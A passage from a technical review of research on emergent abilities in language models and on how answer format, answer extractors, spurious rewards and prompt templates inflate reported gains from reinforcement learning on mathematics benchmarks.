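From the first row to the fourth, the models become better calibrated, meaning their confidence comes to match how often they are right. They don't become better at discrimination, which is giving the right option more probability than the wrong ones. The average probability of the right option stays at 0.25, so it is a better continuous score for detecting whether a model is still guessing.

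On MMLU and C-Eval, the team measured both the Brier score and the probability of the right option. The Brier score fell before the loss reached the 2.2 threshold, but it was no better than 0.75, which a model can get without reading the question. The probability of the right option began to rise only at the threshold. By the same standard, if the team's guess about how Schaeffer and colleagues scaled their scores is right, only the largest LaMDA model did better than chance on the four rescored tasks.

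A model needs some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones to get a Brier score below 0.75, but an overconfident model can have that ability and still score higher. For example, a model that puts all its probability on one option and is right half the time scores 1.0. This hardly matters on MMLU, because accuracy was also at chance.

The same objection applies to perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. Xia and colleagues found that the perplexity of the right options fell smoothly on almost all BIG-Bench tasks. But the perplexity of the wrong options fell too, and the two separated only near the end of training.

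Scores based on probabilities are still useful for some forecasts. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* cites DataDecide, an experiment in which such scores made results on MMLU and four other benchmarks over 80% predictable from 0.01% of the target compute. However, DataDecide compares 25 collections of training text to help developers choose the one that will give the best model. It does not predict when a model's score will rise above chance.

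A flat average may also hide changes that cancel out. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) sorted the questions in six benchmarks by how well models below the threshold had answered them. As models grew, results on the hardest questions got worse before they got better. Results on the easiest questions improved, then got worse, then improved steadily. Averaging these trends can make it look as if models learn nothing until they reach the threshold.

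### Letters, numbers and free text

Continuous scores address the metric explanation, but to assess the format explanation we need to know what kind of answer each task required and whether anyone tried another format.

| Tasks with a jump or bend | Required answer | Under a continuous score | Cloze version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, C-Eval (Du and colleagues) | Letter | Remains | Not tried |
| GSM8K, GSM8K-Chinese (Du and colleagues) | Number after written-out steps | Not tried | Not possible without options |
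| Three BIG-Bench tasks (Du and colleagues) | Not stated | Not tried | Not tried |
| MMLU, CommonsenseQA (Snell and colleagues) | Letter | Remains | Not tried |
| ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag (Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues) | Letter | Remains | Tried, no jump |
| Phonetic transliteration (Wei and colleagues) | Free text | Remains | Not possible without options |

(For MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues list the answer form only as multiple choice, but their discussion of the probabilities of A, B, C and D implies letters.)

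Where researchers have tried a cloze version, the jump has disappeared or, for MMLU in the 56-model study, become a smoother rise. GSM8K has not been tested with a cloze version or a continuous score. Its word problems take several steps, which usually all have to be right, so exact-match scoring could still obscure steady progress. Transliteration is therefore the only task in the table that did not require a letter as the answer and kept its bend under a continuous score, and even that bend may come from learning the answer format.

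The best argument against the format explanation comes from the results on RACE. Like MMLU, RACE consists of multiple-choice exam questions, and Du and colleagues describe the two prompts as similar, with solved examples in both. Yet RACE scores rose from the start. If the models answered RACE by letter when their loss was above 2.2, they could already use letters, so their failure on MMLU must have had another cause. The team suggests that MMLU is harder because it requires knowledge from high school, college or professional courses, while RACE supplies an article containing the answer.

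It is unclear how strong the evidence from RACE is. The team does not specify whether the scorer compared letters or the text of the options. A model may also use letters well on one exam and badly on another, as OLMo-7B-0424 does. And difficulty can't be the whole explanation in general, because HellaSwag's questions produced a jump in the letter format but not in the cloze format.

GSM8K also counts against the format explanation. Its answers are numbers, so learning to use answer letters could not be the single cause of all four bends at a loss of 2.2. Scoring the same checkpoints on MMLU in cloze format would show whether knowledge began to rise before the threshold.

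### Abrupt learning of attention patterns

Benchmark scores reveal little about what changed inside a model. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the change in Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size had ten training runs with different random seeds and 154 checkpoints per run. The team used four tasks in which the model has to predict the next token:

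- copying: finish the second copy of a string that the prompt has already given in full
- in-context repetition: complete "atten" with "tion", after an earlier "attention" in the prompt
- pattern completion: give the next number in a numbered list
- indirect object identification: work out from a sentence about John and Mary that Mary is the one receiving something

In the training runs the team plots, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. For most of training, checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2 billion tokens. Since probability is a continuous score, a threshold in the metric can't have produced the jump. All ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million learned to copy, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned earlier on average, but runs of the same size could differ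 widely.

The jumps coincided with changes in attention patterns, the weights that an attention head gives to each earlier token. To test whether these changes were the cause, Baherwani and colleagues compared the checkpoints just before and just after a jump:

1. They ran the later checkpoint on the prompt and recorded the attention pattern of each head.
2. They ran the earlier checkpoint on the same prompt, but forced one of its heads to use the later pattern, and measured how much the probability of the right token rose.
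3. They repeated this for every head, picked the 16 with the largest effect, and forced all 16 patterns at once.

This recovered most of the jump. The earlier checkpoint could evidently do much of the rest of the computation and mainly lacked the right attention patterns. For copying, it needed one head that attended to the previous token and another that attended to the token to copy.

The patching probably looks more effective than it would on a new prompt, because the team chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt it then used to test them. The team also used only one prompt per task. Other prompts for the same task succeeded at other points in training, so a benchmark score averaged over many prompts would rise less sharply. The models were small and the tasks simple, and Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether larger models acquire more sophisticated abilities in the same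 way.

A second experiment shows why even a continuous score may stay flat. The team trained small transformers to read 16 random bits and predict 16 more. Each output bit depended on whether three particular input bits contained an odd or even number of ones. A model that attends to only two of the three predicts no better than chance, because the third is equally likely to make the total odd or even. The loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped whenever the model found all three inputs for another output bit.

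When the researchers nudged the model's attention towards the right positions, the flat periods vanished. In a harder version, with eight inputs per output, ordinary training made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while training with the nudge succeeded in under 1,000. In most real tasks, a partly correct attention pattern helps more than it does here. But the researchers also found long flat periods in a task where the model only had to attend to three neighbouring cells, and these periods lengthened as the input grew.

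### Training runs that differ only by chance

The variation between Pythia runs fits an earlier finding by Rosie Zhao and colleagues in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, where small counting networks mostly either succeeded or failed. If successful runs score 95% and failed ones 5%, and the share of successful runs rises with model size from 10% to 50% to 90%, the average score rises steadily from 14% to 50% to 86%. But a researcher who trains one model of each size will probably see a jump.

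Zhao and colleagues trained 250 counting networks at each size and 200 networks that did addition. The runs still split into successful and unsuccessful groups when the team replaced exact match with a continuous score, the lowest probability that a network gave to any token of the right answer. In one series of counting networks, the average score fell and then rose as the networks got wider. It fell because a smaller share of runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving. This may explain some of the cases in which Wei observed scores falling before they rose.

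A grammar test gives the clearest case of a split in the skill itself. The networks had to turn statements such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into questions. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, giving "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A simpler, wrong rule moves the first auxiliary verb, giving "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The questions in the training data fitted both rules, and the test used only sentences that distinguish them.

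With three layers, runs clustered around 70%. With six layers, most of the 80 runs scored 100% and some scored 0%. The runs at 0% had also learned to put an auxiliary verb first, so a failure to produce the required form doesn't explain the split. But these were small networks trained on artificial English.

The team also retrained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters on mixtures containing MMLU questions, and linked the split in their results to format failures. When measured with a continuous loss, the runs' MMLU results fell into several clusters, some of which were not visible in accuracy scores, but their training losses formed a single smooth peak. This is a problem for defining emergence by pretraining loss, because runs with nearly the same loss may differ in whether they have the ability.

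Although the timing varies, the order in which abilities appear may be quite regular. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters on 91 simple tasks. For each model, they ranked the tasks by when the model first reached a fixed accuracy. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.81, where 1 would mean the same order. Copying came first, and multi-step arithmetic was among the later skills.

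Models mostly succeeded at combined tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", after they succeeded at the separate steps. This order is partly a result of exact-match scoring, which counts an answer as correct only if both steps are right. The agreement between models also disappeared when Liu and colleagues measured accuracy relative to each model's own best score.

### Sudden changes in format

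A model can change abruptly inside as it learns an answer format. The "correct letter" heads in Chinchilla, which find and copy an option's label, rely on attention patterns similar to those that appeared suddenly in Pythia. In the colour test by Wiegreffe and colleagues, Olmo learned to use letters within a short period of training.

So a jump on MMLU can reflect a real transition in the network without a sudden gain in knowledge of law or medicine. To test this directly, researchers could use the patching method to impose the attention patterns that a later Olmo checkpoint uses to select answer letters on a checkpoint from before the transition. If the earlier checkpoint then scored well above chance on MMLU when answering by letter, it must already have had some of the knowledge.

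Small networks can learn the form of an answer and then its content in separate steps. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) describes models trained on strings of equations in which combining two elements gives a third. Early in training, the models spread their probability almost evenly over all the elements that could be answers. The next sharp drop in loss came when they learned to copy the correct element from an earlier equation. Du and colleagues' MMLU models may have gone through a similar stage before the threshold, since their Brier scores fell while their accuracy stayed at 25%.

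*Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that changes inside a model and changes in its behavior need not happen at the same time or be equally sudden. A model may learn the parts of an ability gradually and show the ability suddenly once it has learned the last part. It may also stop showing an ability it still has.

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, found examples of this in OLMo3-32B, an open model. One prompt contains solved arithmetic problems whose answers happen to be 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. A model can do the subtraction and answer 8, or continue the sequence and answer 4. On such prompts, OLMo3-32B answered correctly 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

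The model's pretraining loss looked stable throughout, and the swings remained when the team scored the difference in probability between the right and wrong answers. Du and colleagues' definition implies that an ability that appears at some loss should remain at any lower loss, but this ability disappeared and returned while the loss barely changed.

At 2.19 trillion tokens, the model seems to have changed whether it treated the examples as sums to work out or as a sequence to continue. It probably had not forgotten how to subtract, since its scores on ordinary benchmarks, including word problems, stayed steady across checkpoints. The result also did not depend on the model's ability to write a number, because Wen and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two answers directly.

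## Reinforcement learning on mathematics: gains in reasoning and gains in answer format

The jumps in score described so far appeared between models of different sizes or during one model's pretraining. Reinforcement learning can raise scores just as steeply in a few dozen training steps, without changing the model's size. In one experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 69.8% in 60 steps. Part of a gain like this comes from the model learning to finish its solutions and put the answer where the scoring program can extract it, rather than from better reasoning.

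The share of the gain that comes from answer format depends on the test. In the most direct measurement, format accounted for 82% of the reported gain on multiple-choice exams outside mathematics and almost none of the gain on mathematics.

### How a reward for right answers teaches a format

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and code. The model writes several responses to each problem, and training makes the better ones more likely. Most of the studies below use a method called GRPO, which gives response i the advantage

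A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

where r_i is the reward, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. The mean and standard deviation cover all the responses to the same problem. If two of eight responses are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the right responses get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training raises the probability of the first group and lowers that of the second. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

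The program typically finds the answer by looking for \boxed{}, a LaTeX command that draws a frame around the final result. Suppose four of the eight responses reach the right answer but only two of them box it. A program that reads only boxed answers gives the other two a reward of 0, so training discourages them as strongly as the four wrong ones. Training therefore rewards format as well as correctness.

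### One set of outputs, two extractors

The answer extractor can cause the same problem in testing. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives the example of a question about a runner's average speed from the ARC-Challenge science test. Alibaba's base model Qwen2.5-7B ends its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." A version trained by reinforcement learning ends with "Anna's average speed is \boxed{B}." Both are right, but an extractor that reads only boxed answers marks the base model's answer wrong.

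The second model comes from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a project that applied RLVR directly to base models from several families. Over 500 ARC-Challenge questions, the box-only extractor reports that the training raised accuracy by 30.6 points. Lyu rescored the same outputs with a "fixed extractor", which also accepts a letter after "the answer is", "Answer:", "option" or "choice", or alone on a line. The gain shrank to 9.8 points. Lyu calls the missing part the format gain and defines

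format share = (reported gain − gain under the fixed extractor) / reported gain

which is 68% here.

Lyu then compared seven pairs of models, each a base model and its RLVR-trained version, using extractors copied from six public code repositories. Every model answered every question under two prompts, one of which asked for a boxed answer. The main result comes from MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge, which are outside the mathematics the models trained on. On these benchmarks, four pairs, all with about 7 billion parameters, had a clear gain that the fixed extractor could measure. Their average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with the fixed one. Across all these comparisons, the format share was 82%.

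Across six of the pairs, the trained models put 58.3% of their readable answers on these exams in a box, compared with 26.6% for the base models. The format share was still 79% when the prompt asked for a box, so asking helped less than one might expect.

Lyu wrote the fixed extractor, so its rules could have produced the result. As a check, two language models read 2,720 of the responses without access to the correct answers or the identity of the model that wrote each response, and a third resolved their disagreements. Based on these readings, the format share was 77%.

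### When the fixed extractor is wrong

On the ARC-Challenge outputs from the example, the reported effect of the training ranges from a large gain to a small loss:

| Extractor | Where it looks | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, Open-Reasoner-Zero | The last box | +30.6 points |
| Lyu's fixed extractor | A box or a stated letter | +9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | A box, then letters in the text | +1.0 |
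| simple-evals | A line reading "Answer: X" | −1.8 |

The third row is probably closest to the truth. Qwen's extractor recognised 43 right answers from the base model that the fixed extractor had missed, mostly because the model wrote the whole option on its own line. Both models were 90% accurate on a sample of 80 questions graded by the language-model readers. The training may therefore have brought no improvement on this test, in which case even the 9.8-point gain would be mostly due to format.

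The fixed extractor can also make a trained model look worse. In a pilot with Llama 3.1 8B on 100 questions, it found an answer in 80 of the base model's outputs but only 53 of the trained model's. Accuracy on those outputs was 73.8% and 75.5%, respectively. Multiplying the two rates for each model, as in the earlier formula, gives scores of 59% and 40%. The trained model therefore appears to lose 19 points, even though it was no less accurate when the extractor found an answer. Lyu's main result excludes comparisons in which the extractor finds answers much more often for one model than for the other.

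Gains are harder to classify when a model gives no answer at all. In another pilot, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MMLU, the fixed extractor found no answer in 45% of the base model's outputs and 24% of the trained model's. Accuracy on the rest was nearly equal, at 55.8% and 56.7%. The score under the fixed extractor still rose by 12.4 points. Lyu's method counts this gain as better answers, though almost all of it comes from answering more often. If a model rambles until it runs out of space, its output contains no right answer for the extractor to miss, but the model may have been able to give one. How much of this gain counts as format therefore depends partly on how format is defined.

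### Rewarding the format alone

Researchers can also train a model with a reward that ignores whether the answer is right, instead of rescoring outputs. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B a reward of 1 whenever its answer had a valid mathematical format. Over the first 15 steps (1,920 problems), accuracy rose as fast as with a reward for correct answers. They attribute about 85% of the improvement to this early phase of format learning. After that, the format-only run had barely improved further by step 100. This fits the pattern Donoway and colleagues described, in which a model learns the format first and the skill later.

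The table shows average scores on MATH-500 and two American school competitions, AMC 2023 and the harder AIME 2024. The last column is the gain from the format reward divided by the gain from the correctness reward.

| Model | Before | Format reward | Correctness reward | Ratio of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 41.0 | 43.1 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 51.6 | 53.0 | 91% |
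| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 62.6 | 64.5 | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with further pretraining | 18.7 | 30.4 | 38.7 | 58% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.2 | 13.1 | 101% |
| Mathstral 7B (Mistral) | 23.6 | 27.7 | 32.9 | 44% |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one extra right answer raises an average by 1.1 points and small differences mean little. The larger gaps for the Llama and Mistral models, 8.3 and 5.2 points, suggest that learning which answers were right helped these two models more.

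Adding a bonus for responses of moderate length, still without checking any answers, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average to 56.8, higher than with the correctness reward. This shows that right answers aren't needed as a training signal, but the gain may not have been only in format, since a longer response also leaves room for more working.

### One practice problem and 1,860 steps

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem about the pressure of wind on a sail. When they rewarded correct answers, the model's MATH-500 score rose from 36.0% to 72.8%, and its average over six mathematics tests rose from 17.6% to 35.0%. When they rewarded the model only for giving an answer the scorer could read, training on the same problem raised the scores to 65.4% and 29.2%. The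 format reward thus produced 80% of the correct-answer reward's gain on MATH-500 and 67% of its average gain.

The ratio was lower on some other tests. When Wang and colleagues used 1,209 practice problems instead of one, the format reward raised the score on Minerva Math, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, from 8.1% to 17.6%, and the correctness reward raised it to 32.4%.

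They also counted the responses with a boxed answer during the one-problem run and had another language model judge whether each response contained the right answer, boxed or not. The last column of this table is the extractor's score divided by the share of responses with a box, which approximates the accuracy of the boxed answers.

| Training step | Responses with a box | Extractor's score | Judge's score | Score / share with a box |
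|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.6% | 36.0% | 35.8% | 60% |
| 20 | 83.6% | 53.8% | 57.2% | 64% |
| 60 | 97.4% | 69.8% | 70.6% | 72% |
| 500 | 96.6% | 70.4% | 71.8% | 73% |
| 1,860 | 94.2% | 74.0% | 74.6% | 79% |

Accuracy closely followed the number of boxed responses up to step 60. That number then levelled off, while accuracy kept improving on MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench, another competition test. The last 4.2 points on MATH-500 can't come from more boxed responses, because there were slightly fewer of them at the end. Over the whole run, the larger share of boxed responses accounts for 21 to 27 of the 38 points gained, depending on which factor the calculation changes first. That estimate assumes the problems whose answers the model boxed at the start were no easier than the rest, which may be wrong.

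The judge's scores rule out the simplest version of the format explanation, that the untrained model was solving problems and merely leaving out the box. In that case, the judge would have scored it much higher than the extractor did. Many of its responses contained no answer because it had started to repeat itself. In one, it copied out the problem and then wrote ".Highlight" over and over. About 40% of this model's MATH-500 responses ended in such repetition, compared with about 2% for a Llama model that its developer had tuned to follow instructions. A reward for a readable answer teaches the model to stop in time to give one. Wang and colleagues got the score to 63.4% in 20 steps without any reward, using only a training term that encourages varied output, and suspect that this too repaired the format.

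### Rewarding confidence in models that already follow instructions

A model tuned to follow instructions has less format left to learn. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, tested six such models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. Their method, RENT, rewards a model for being confident, as measured by the entropy of its token probabilities. Entropy is low when most of the probability is on one token. The method needs no answer key, and they compared it with a reward for format alone. These are averages over the six models:

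| Test | Before | Format reward | RENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.3% | 79.0% | 80.7% |
| MATH-500 | 58.9% | 60.7% | 63.8% |
| AMC | 31.5% | 34.7% | 38.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 7.2% | 9.7% | 12.8% |
| GPQA (doctoral-level science) | 23.5% | 29.1% | 31.9% |

RENT beat the format reward in 25 of the 30 combinations of model and test. Its largest lead was on AIME 2024, where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 11.0% before training, 15.6% with the format reward and 27.0% with RENT. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test, the average score before training was below the 25% expected from guessing. The scorer probably couldn't read some of the answers, which would explain why the format reward helped so much there.

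Prabhudesai and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason better, but on every benchmark except GSM8K, the models trained on the test questions, without seeing the answers. On GSM8K, which has separate training problems, RENT's lead over the format reward came almost entirely from the Mistral model. The other models averaged 86.9% with the format reward and 87.0% with RENT.

The comparison also assumes that a format reward teaches only format, but another of their results casts doubt on this. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 77.4% on MATH-500, 45.9% on AMC and 15.6% on AIME when trained with random rewards, and 77.4%, 45.8% and 15.6% when trained with the format reward.

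### Random rewards and the Qwen models

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found much larger effects of random rewards in the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. After 300 steps, its MATH-500 score had risen from 49.4% by these amounts:

| What the reward depended on | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance (half of all responses) | 21.4 |
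| Any non-empty box | 13.8 |

A random reward contains no information about mathematics or boxed answers. The later revision by Shao and colleagues attributes its effect to a limit in GRPO on how far training can move a token's probability before the model writes new responses. With a limit of 20%, for example, a token with a probability of 0.9 would have to exceed 1 to reach the upper limit, so the limit blocks only decreases. Random increases and decreases then don't cancel out, and the model does more of what it already tended to do. Xin and colleagues switched this limit off and still got most of their gain from rewarding format and length, so the limit can't explain their result.

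Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to write Python code as part of a solution and generate the output itself, since it cannot run the code. It did this in 65% of its MATH-500 responses before training and in more than 90% after training with any of the uninformative rewards. Responses with code were correct 60.9% of the time, and those without code 28.0%.

To test whether code caused the gains, Shao and colleagues rewarded responses only if they contained a box and no Python. The gain from the format reward disappeared. The box reward may have worked by encouraging code, with the box itself contributing little, or discouraging code may have lost the model about as many right answers as the boxes gained. Code can't fully explain the gain. By step 150 the format reward had raised the score by 22 points, and more frequent code would account for only about 9 of them if accuracy with and without code had stayed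 the same. Less repetition is another likely cause.

These effects depend heavily on the model family. Random and incorrect rewards nearly always failed to help the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, and the format reward did little for most of them. Xin and colleagues got gains from a format reward on Llama and Mistral models, but both had already received extra mathematical training. Lyu's 82% also mostly reflects Qwen models, because three Qwen pairs account for 98.5% of the total reported gain. *SimpleRL-Zoo* adds that Qwen2.5 models saw so much synthetic text in pretraining that they can already follow instructions, which makes them unusual base models.

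Memorised test questions may be another reason why Qwen models gain so easily. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that contamination makes results on these models unreliable. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks inside the network for a switch from reasoning to recall, but it treats every question that the model newly gets right as leaked, which assumes much of what it sets out to show. AIME 2025 is a cleaner test because its questions are newer than the models. When Shao and colleagues used it, the correctness reward had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed scores by −0.4 to +4.5 points. However, Xin and colleagues report considerable gains on recent tests without using any right answers.

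The conference version of *Spurious Rewards*, presented at ICML in 2026, recommends testing new training methods on several model families and including a run with a spurious reward as a control.

### Prompts that hide what a base model can do

The starting score matters as much as the final one, and for Qwen base models it depends strongly on the template, the fixed text that researchers wrap around each question. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tried several templates before any reinforcement learning. The R1 template, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a conversation in which an assistant reasons first and then answers, each between special tags. The Qwen template asks for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed answer. These are average scores on five mathematics tests:

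| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Four solved examples | 19.7% | 23.8% |
| Qwen template | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| The question alone | 33.1% | 38.2% |

The larger model solved more than a third of the problems when given only the question, but scored zero with the R1 template. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's pretraining included questions joined directly to their answers, which would make a bare question the prompt closest to its training data. Llama and DeepSeek base models, by contrast, needed a template to answer reliably instead of continuing the question.

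With suitable practice problems, reinforcement learning then brought the 1.5-billion-parameter model to about 40% whichever template it used. This was a gain of 32 points with the R1 template, 16 with the Qwen template and 7 with no template. Liu and colleagues say that in the first two cases the template destroyed an ability that the training then rebuilt.

Even an irrelevant prompt can raise a model's score without any training. The post *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the team behind the random-reward experiments, reports that a prompt of LaTeX placeholder text raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default Qwen prompt.

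### What remains after controlling for format

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued in a 2025 essay that reinforcement learning should at least beat putting a few solved examples in the prompt, which requires no training. Wang and colleagues made that comparison using the sail problem as the only example. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 22.4% over six tests at first, 37.4% with the solved problem in the prompt and 40.2% after training on it. Training therefore beat prompting by 2.8 points for this model, and by 9.5 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The prompting result depended on the choice of example, since four official examples from Qwen left the larger model slightly below its starting average.

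Lyu found that almost all of the gain on mathematics problems also appeared with a second extractor. Both the base models and the trained models boxed their answers in 96% to 97% of the readable responses to MATH-500 and GSM8K. In the eight comparisons with a clear gain, the average gain was 9.7 points with the box-only extractor and 9.6 with the fixed extractor. All eight involve Qwen models that started from prompts with a template, so part of the gain may still be recovery from a poor prompt.

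A larger model also kept its gains outside mathematics. Lyu tested Qwen2.5-32B and a version trained with DAPO, another reinforcement learning recipe, and found a format share of only 2%. That figure overstates how well the extractors agree. When the prompt didn't ask for a box, the box-only extractors read at most 3% of the base model's answers and 19% of the trained model's, so the gain they reported was about right only by coincidence. The prompt that asks for a box gives a better comparison, because the base model then used one 99.2% of the time. With that prompt, the reported gain was 6.4 points and the fixed extractor measured 5.8. A single pair of models can't show whether the difference from the smaller models is due to size or to the training recipe.

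Lyu did not reproduce any developer's published scores, so the 82% doesn't apply to them directly. Lyu also surveyed 17 published results on multiple-choice exams outside mathematics. At least 13 of them relied on extracting an answer from generated text, so they could contain the same error. Developers could measure this error with little work by running a second extractor on their stored outputs.

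The remaining gain may not be new reasoning either. Lyu cites experiments by Yue and colleagues in which models trained with RLVR solved more problems than their base models when each had a few attempts at a problem, but fewer when each had many. On that evidence, the training mainly makes a model more likely to reach on the first try an answer it could already find occasionally. Users would notice the improvement, but a forecaster could have predicted much of it by sampling the base model enough times.
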